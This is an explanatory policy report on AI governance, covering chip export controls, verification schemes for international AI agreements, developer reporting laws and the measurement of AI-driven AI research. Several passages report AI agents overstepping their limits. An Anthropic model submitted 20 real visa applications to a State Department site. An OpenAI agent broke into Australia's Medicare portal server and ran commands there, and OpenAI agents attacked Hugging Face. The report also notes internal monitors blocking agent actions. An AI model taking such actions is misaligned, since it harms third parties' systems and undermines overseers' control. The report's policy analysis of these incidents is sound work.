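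Congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes two related measures in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. All three measures aim to keep technology from China, so they give Beijing no reason to help with the checks.

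### Checks that rivals could accept

An agreement to limit AI development would need a different kind of check, carried out on each state's territory with its consent. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep detailed records of its training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, then repeat small parts of the recorded training to check that this produced matching weights. A fingerprint that matched no record could expose an undeclared run. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

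Sampling is best at detecting large violations. If a secret run used 1% of a country's chips and each of those chips had stored a fingerprint, inspectors who tested 300 of the country's chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. If the run used 0.1%, their chance would be only 26%. The scheme would therefore suit an agreement on the largest training runs much better than one on small models with dangerous abilities.

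*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) covers a wider range of checks and divides verification into four parts. The table compares these with what observers can use now.

| What inspectors must establish | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims | Company records and interviews with staff, if the company cooperates | Records from chips or attached devices that a rival state would trust |
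| Declared models have the required properties, such as certain test results | Government testers, for models they have access to | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, without exposing its secrets |
| The developer has accounted for all the computing at known data centres | Outside estimates of capacity | A trustworthy account of what the chips did |
| Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered stock of chips | Satellites, sales estimates and intelligence agencies | A complete register of chips and reliable location checks |

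Public observation helps mainly with the last two rows. Baker and colleagues want states to cover all four rows with six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

The proposal includes six layers of detection because any of them could fail. If each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if one weakness disabled three of them, the chance of missing it would rise to 12.5%. This could easily happen, for instance if a chip maker's error affected both the security features and the devices that depended on them.

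The layers that rely on people could start first. Intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects, and interviews need an agreement but no new technology. Senator Rounds's whistleblower bill, which the Senate has passed, would give the Commerce Department's export-control bureau 120 days to set up a secure platform for reports of chip smuggling. It would also pay informants 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. But it is a domestic bill about exports, and a scheme for Chinese and American engineers to safely report treaty violations would be much harder to arrange.

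Hardware would take longer because engineers would first have to design the features and devices and test them against determined attackers, and nobody can reliably say how long that would take. The features would then reach only new chips. If the computing power of chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the features, about 60% of the world's AI compute would have them after one year and 84% after two. That would require manufacturers in every major country to take part, and the remaining 16% would still be enough for several very large projects. Devices that inspectors attach from outside could cover old chips sooner but would require much more intrusive access.

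Politics may delay verification more than engineering does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) considers several possible agreements and how states could check each one. It argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it. But a government may not pay for verification technology until an agreement looks likely, and may not consider an agreement until the technology exists.

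### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, and called the dialogue's subject "Super Intelligence". China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

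In a speech that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would help each government's testers, but it would not by itself let them test the other country's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, quotes more general remarks by Xi about guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither side has announced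 any inspection of chips, data centres or models, so each must still judge what the other is building from its own intelligence and public evidence.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the present US-China relationship allows, but he sees some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments could use the channel if, for example, an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. He says they would need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Before that, each would have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents.

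## What do developers have to tell governments?

Developers of the largest models must report some incidents and risk assessments to governments, but they rarely have to tell officials about a model while it is still in training. The United States had a broad rule requiring this from 2023 until January 2025, and the European Union has a narrower one. Of the main laws, only California's SB 53 requires developers to report regularly to officials about models they use internally.

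| Rule | What the developer reports | To whom | When | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training plans, security, control of model weights, safety test results | Department of Commerce | On an ongoing basis | Both, above 10^26 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, serious incidents, technical documents on request | European Commission | Within two weeks for a new model; "without undue delay" for incidents | Training, if the model is meant for the EU market. Mostly not internal use |
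| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days or 24 hours for incidents; normally every three months for summaries | Internal use, but no notice of training runs |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, a statement identifying the developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents; every two years for the statement | Developers need a statement before they develop a model, but it doesn't follow each run |
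| China's generative AI measures | Security assessment, details of algorithms | Cyberspace Administration of China | Around the launch of a public service | Neither |

### What each law covers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to a tracking system. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report their location and capacity. A site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would have just met that threshold. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

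The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching the threshold, or after learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well ahead and know roughly how much compute they will use, so the notice should normally arrive much earlier than two weeks after the threshold is reached. A site that sustains 4 × 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^25 FLOP in under three days. If the two weeks began only then, the run could be close to 6 × 10^25 FLOP before the developer had to notify the Commission.

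Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market, and exempts research and testing before that point. A company that used its best model only internally could mostly stay outside the Act.

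California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, these companies must share their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models with the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The bill text posted by the law firm Sidley Austin requires only a summary of each assessment, so officials may not see the tests behind the developer's conclusions.

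SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. The report can be very short. The legal database Counsel Stack lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use was involved. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control or a theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

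New York set a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, although its final text borrows some key definitions from California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York will also require a form of registration. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if the ownership of the model or other reported facts change. This would give officials part of the list of developers that a licensing system needs, but updates would be much too infrequent to track training, since a developer can finish several models in two years.

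China regulates services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Officials can also ask about its training data. The measures exclude developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a very capable model for its own use without filing anything under them. The Chinese government may well learn of such a model in other ways, but a foreign observer who relied on the published lists of approved services would miss it.

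### Voluntary channels

American federal officials now depend largely on companies' cooperation. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute now known as CAISI access to major new models before release, and developers have made similar arrangements with the UK's AI Security Institute. A June 2026 executive order also relies on voluntary participation in pre-release testing, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Testers can find abilities the developer overlooked, but they usually start when a model is nearly finished, and the developer decides which models they see.

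In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball describes it as self-regulation based on internal controls and independent audits (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is one page long and creates no enforceable federal duties (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, 2026).

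CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. These checks are worthwhile, but they mainly inform auditors and company directors, and none of the milestones requires a company to send its findings to the government.

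A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is supposed to create a direct channel between developers and the government. President Trump announced it on 4 October, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It therefore can't fine a company that ignores it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, is designing a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions.

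*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, at a meeting where no new laws or rules were discussed. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on what responsibility the federal government should have for them, according to *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (The Business Times). The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement, or on 12 February if they run from the adoption of the charter.

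The defence act for fiscal 2026 separately requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes analysing the technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so the US government could receive two official assessments within about two weeks.

The force's first case involved a company that had reported its own incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and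 its leaders warned that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification".

A month later, Shorouk News reports, officials offered an incentive by urging agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, because fear of enforcement might stop AI companies from sharing important information. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The two versions would have quite different effects. A hospital that was attacked despite reasonable defences has a good claim to leniency, much stronger than that of a developer whose own agent carried out the attack.

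### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the server behind Medicare's statistics portal. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

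Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Australian dates | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

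OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so the company may have learned of it earlier. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay before its email to "validating and investigating the facts". It then sent the email to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

If the reporting deadlines had applied and had run from 12 August, Australia's email of 10 September would have missed all of them.

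| Deadline | Report due by | Why it probably didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | The law begins in 2027, and its definitions partly follow California's |
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The model was internal, and the Act mainly covers models on the market |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | The breach caused no death or injury |

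The executive order of 2023 would have been little help even if it were still in force. American officials might have learned from it that the model existed and how it had done in safety tests, but it didn't require developers to report incidents promptly. In California, OpenAI would have had to report the incident if the agent had deceived the company itself in a sufficiently dangerous way. The published accounts describe the agent getting around a website's blocks, not deceiving OpenAI.

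So no AI reporting rule then in force would clearly have brought the news sooner. A report under any of these laws would also have gone to a government other than Australia's. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that California officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the US federal government and appropriate state agencies. Australia would have depended on someone in Washington to pass the report on.

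OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, with six cases that apparently didn't include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the breach was left out because incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", on which the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication is reasonable, since the details could help other attackers before the owner has repaired the fault, but that doesn't justify keeping the news from the owner.

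The obvious remedy is to require developers to warn the owner of any computer system that their agents enter without permission. If the deadline were 72 hours after discovery, Australia would have been warned by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was. That deadline would not shorten the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the breach. If developers also had to screen their agents' logs within two weeks, the warning would have come by 6 July. Screening would still miss some breaches, and it would have to be mostly automatic, because OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of runs.

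Governments are considering wider rules. Australia plans AI safety legislation in 2027. California Governor Gavin Newsom's 85-page plan would extend disclosure rules to loss-of-control scenarios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Depending on how legislators define loss of control, those rules could cover a breach in which nobody is hurt.

### Objections to reporting duties

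Reporting costs little for the companies concerned, though developers object to the expense. If it took ten employees at $300,000 each, the bill would be $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million line. Duplication is a stronger objection. California and New York have different deadlines and forms, Illinois has its own measure in SB 315, and the EU requires different documents. Engineers who are trying to stop an intrusion shouldn't have to write four versions of the same account. A common form would solve much of this, and so would an agreement among authorities to accept one another's reports.

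A second drawback, harder to measure, is that companies may look less carefully for problems if whatever they find can be used against them. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023), Mulani and Whittlestone worried that reporting could discourage laboratories from running tests that might reveal risks. They suggested that government give specific assurances about how it would use the information, and possibly protection from liability. The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI searched its own records. A deadline that starts at discovery has the same weakness, because it never begins if the company doesn't look.

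Liability relief encourages companies to report incidents by reducing what a report costs them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that officials will discover an incident it conceals. California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for concealing one incident is at most $300,000. If lawyers, bad publicity and further investigations would make a report cost more than that, a company that cared only about money would stay silent. In Europe, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, so the expected penalty at the same 30% chance would be $180 million. Europe therefore has much less need to offer relief. California could increase its penalties, make discovery more likely or reduce the cost of reporting, and it would probably have to do more than one of these.

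Some of what developers report needs to be kept secret. A report on a planned training run could reveal a company's strategy to competitors, and a description of an unrepaired flaw would be useful to criminals. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that only a few trusted officials see unredacted reports, and that officials and laboratories agree on who else may receive each piece of information. They thought a small unit with strict security was unlikely to leak. That is plausible, though a foreign intelligence service would have an obvious reason to try to get the reports. Confidentiality also prevents the public from judging whether officials are acting on them.

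Compute is a weak legal test for danger. A developer could train a private model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then distil it into a smaller one. If the smaller model needed only 3% as much compute, as DistilBERT did, its training would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds. Rules can cover the smaller model by also counting the compute used to train the larger one, but legislators would still have to revise any fixed threshold as methods improve and more models exceed it.

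Compute is useful for setting a threshold because a developer knows it before the model exists, when officials can't yet ask for test results. It therefore makes sense to use a threshold to decide who must answer questions, and to use tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. The EU partly works this way. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Australia would not have got a warning from any compute threshold, though, because the breach depended on what the agent was allowed to do and how closely OpenAI was watching.

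The most serious objection is that officials mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, gives some idea of the problem. In September, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the July attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and he served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office also says that the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents.

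No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which suggests that the state's own AI law gave Bonta little basis for a case. Even a subpoena, a far stronger tool than a reporting form, had not got him the answers he wanted after about two months.

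Governments have several ways to check what developers tell them. SB 53 forbids developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Outside estimates of a company's computing power can expose an implausible training report. Auditors can read internal logs, and Newsom's plan would also check that the auditors' assessments are accurate. The Commission can examine a model directly. All of these checks work better when reports are detailed, because a specific statement is much easier to disprove than a vague one.

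### The British proposal

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed starting with a voluntary pilot in which leading laboratories would send the UK government a "training run report" before training, periodically during it, and before and after release. Each version would be more complete than the last. The first would be due at least a month before training began, and another at least a month before release. The proposal asked for much more than Whittlestone's plan with Clark two years earlier, which mostly relied on ordinary customer access.

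The reports would cover the amount of compute and number of chips, the location and owner of the hardware, the model's intended uses, and every evaluation with its results. The laboratories already had most of this information, because they had to budget for compute and test their models anyway. Three laboratories had just promised the British government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone argued that this access couldn't replace the reports. They said officials lacked the skill to run some of the tests, couldn't learn certain facts by using a model, and would get access only after training had finished.

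A month is too little time to prepare a new law, but it is enough to arrange a security test or warn the operators of critical services. Advance reports would also let officials check their forecasts. The scheme was voluntary, so a company under pressure from competitors could leave it or send less detailed reports just when its models became most worrying. The pilot would be most useful for testing the form before legislators made a version of it compulsory.

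### The staff an authority needs

Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. If about 15 new models a year qualified and developers filed four reports on each, the team would receive 60 reports a year. Two experts, each working 220 days a year, could spend a combined total of about seven working days on each report, which is enough to read it carefully but not to repeat many of its tests.

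Responding to incidents takes a larger team because they can happen at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and illness. A permanent authority would also need a range of skills that few officials have.

| What arrives | Who can make use of it |
|---|---|
| Planned compute and numbers of chips | An engineer who can estimate when the run will finish and compare the figures with outside evidence |
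| Results of capability tests | A scientist who has run similar tests and can tell when a developer has tested too gently |
| A summary of risk from internal use | Someone who knows how laboratories use agents and which logs to ask for |
| An incident report | A security analyst who can contact the affected organisation immediately |
| A warning that affects several departments | A senior official with direct access to ministers |

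New York at least requires large developers to pay a "required share" when they file their disclosure statements, presumably to help fund the new office. Offering competitive salaries is a harder problem, because the same companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested secondments from research organisations. These are quick to arrange, but officials who expect to return to the industry may be reluctant to challenge it.

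Australia already had many of the people it needed in September. The agency that runs Medicare's systems has a security centre that operates around the clock, and the country had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year. But OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the mailbox, and the institute heard about the breach only on the ninth day, after a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told it. A briefing on 18 September called the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. Within days the prime minister ordered an urgent review, which will inform the country's AI legislation.

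## How much AI research is done by AI?

By Anthropic's own count, its Claude models led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with almost none in February. AI research automation, the share of the work of improving AI that is done by AI systems, is clearly rising fast. How much this speeds up research is far less clear, and nearly all the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves.

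Forecasters need this information because they mostly extend past trends, and people did nearly all the research behind those trends. In the export-control example, a capability that needed 1,000 times today's effective compute was 2.6 years away. If AI doubles the speed at which researchers find better methods, the threefold annual gain in efficiency becomes ninefold, and the wait falls to 1.8 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI accelerates AI research.

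AI's contribution to AI research is hard for observers to track because a company can use a new model in its own research for months before customers see any benefit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls increasingly automated research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though some of the experts saw it as just an extension of existing software tools.

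### What the companies measure

The simplest measure is the share of new code that models write. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. TechSpot puts Google's share at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. These percentages do not distinguish a routine test from a new training method. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

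Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover programming and the rest of AI research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", which Raj (*AI is now building AI*) explains as completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

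IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To produce the figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude grader assigned levels of AI use. In August, over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

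If both copies of Claude misjudge a task in the same way, nobody will notice unless a person checks. The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved, because the index counts tasks that reach level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of all tasks up to it.

OpenAI has published figures on effort and success instead. On 6 September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not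 how many researchers they could replace. Time that agents spend on failed tasks counts as much as time spent on successful ones.

OpenAI's success rates are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out cases with no clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of it. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

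Companies can compare models more directly by giving each one the same task. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The improvement between models is large, but research tasks rarely have a single number to optimise, as this one does.

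Anthropic has also tested research judgement by showing models a work session from just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. The test uses only moments when the researcher went wrong, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

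Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes five times as fast at most. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here, s is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster AI does that part.

| Share of working time automated | Speed-up if AI does that part four times faster | Speed-up if AI does that part instantly |
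|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 80% | 2.5× | 5× |
| 90% | 3.1× | 10× |
| 99% | 3.9× | 100× |

The share of research done by AI has to be a share of researchers' time, but most published figures don't measure time. If researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI does 80% of that instantly, they save 24% of their time and work 1.3 times as fast. The 26% row isn't an estimate for Anthropic, because Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead.

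The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to hold back progress more as other limits ease. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

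Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed project. If agents reduce the time researchers spend on experiments, researchers may try ideas they would never have had time for, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

Companies have tried to measure AI's overall effect on productivity by asking their staff. Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold gain, whereas technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size and wording and because people answer such questions unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly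 well before it is fully automated.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but the estimate's interval was wide enough to be consistent with Anthropic's finding.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better models help researchers find better methods, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stop adding staff and compute. Their condition is

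a × b × c > 1

where each letter stands for one step of the loop. The last step, c, is how much more capable a model becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises. They estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle step, b, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point. The first, a, is how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.

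The loop therefore sustains itself if b is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when programmers were getting no clear gain from AI. Even if the fourfold gain that staff reported were correct, it would amount to only 9% per point over those 16 points, and meeting the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

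The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay, and research effort still triples, then a is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate of b. If the true productivity gain was twofold instead of fourfold, b is about 4%, which is below the threshold under either assumption about efficiency. An average since early 2025 may also obscure a recent rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

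Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may later weaken. AI may first improve whatever is easiest to check, and some of these improvements have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think a "growth spurt" of this kind is likely, and that progress in programming and mathematics could accelerate far beyond progress in messier kinds of work.

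A loop that falls short of the threshold should still concern a government. In the earlier example, a single doubling of research speed brought the capability forward by about nine months, without any further acceleration.

### Papers that their human rivals rejected

The best independent test so far covers the open-ended work that most of these figures leave out. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would any conference submission.

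The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions close to the human researchers' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received an acceptance, and they responded mostly by adding caveats. They finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

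Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan were already known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, so some readers will distrust their choice of test. But a second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The team has also released the material from the paper that is now public so that other experts can judge it.

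The result also fits OpenAI's figures, since an agent that often needs a person to step in during a one-day task will probably go astray if left alone for six days. Agents may still be useful to a researcher who checks on them every few hours. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with some of them.

### Common measures and outside checks

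Outsiders can't easily compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-days, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish three common measures: how much of their research is done by AI, how they oversee their agents, and how they divide computing power between safety and other AI research. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that the company has urged other leading developers to do the same.

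The other two measures need to be interpreted as carefully as the index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. Safety work received about 6% of research computing power in one week of July, but Anthropic notes that safety research can take a lot of staff time without using much compute.

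Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish more, including the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their research spending on staff, data, experiments and agents, and the share of technical advances that come from AI. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. A company could run one by giving a new model to half of its teams a month early. It would lose a little time but get an estimate of b, the least certain number in the calculation above.

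Sarma and colleagues say competition and fear of regulation or bad publicity make each company reluctant to publish first. They suggest agreeing on standard measures across the industry, perhaps with government help. OpenAI says the law should require developers to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want companies to share these figures, but would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents. One bill they describe, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Agents mostly work on instructions, so that wording might exclude nearly all the automation described in this section.

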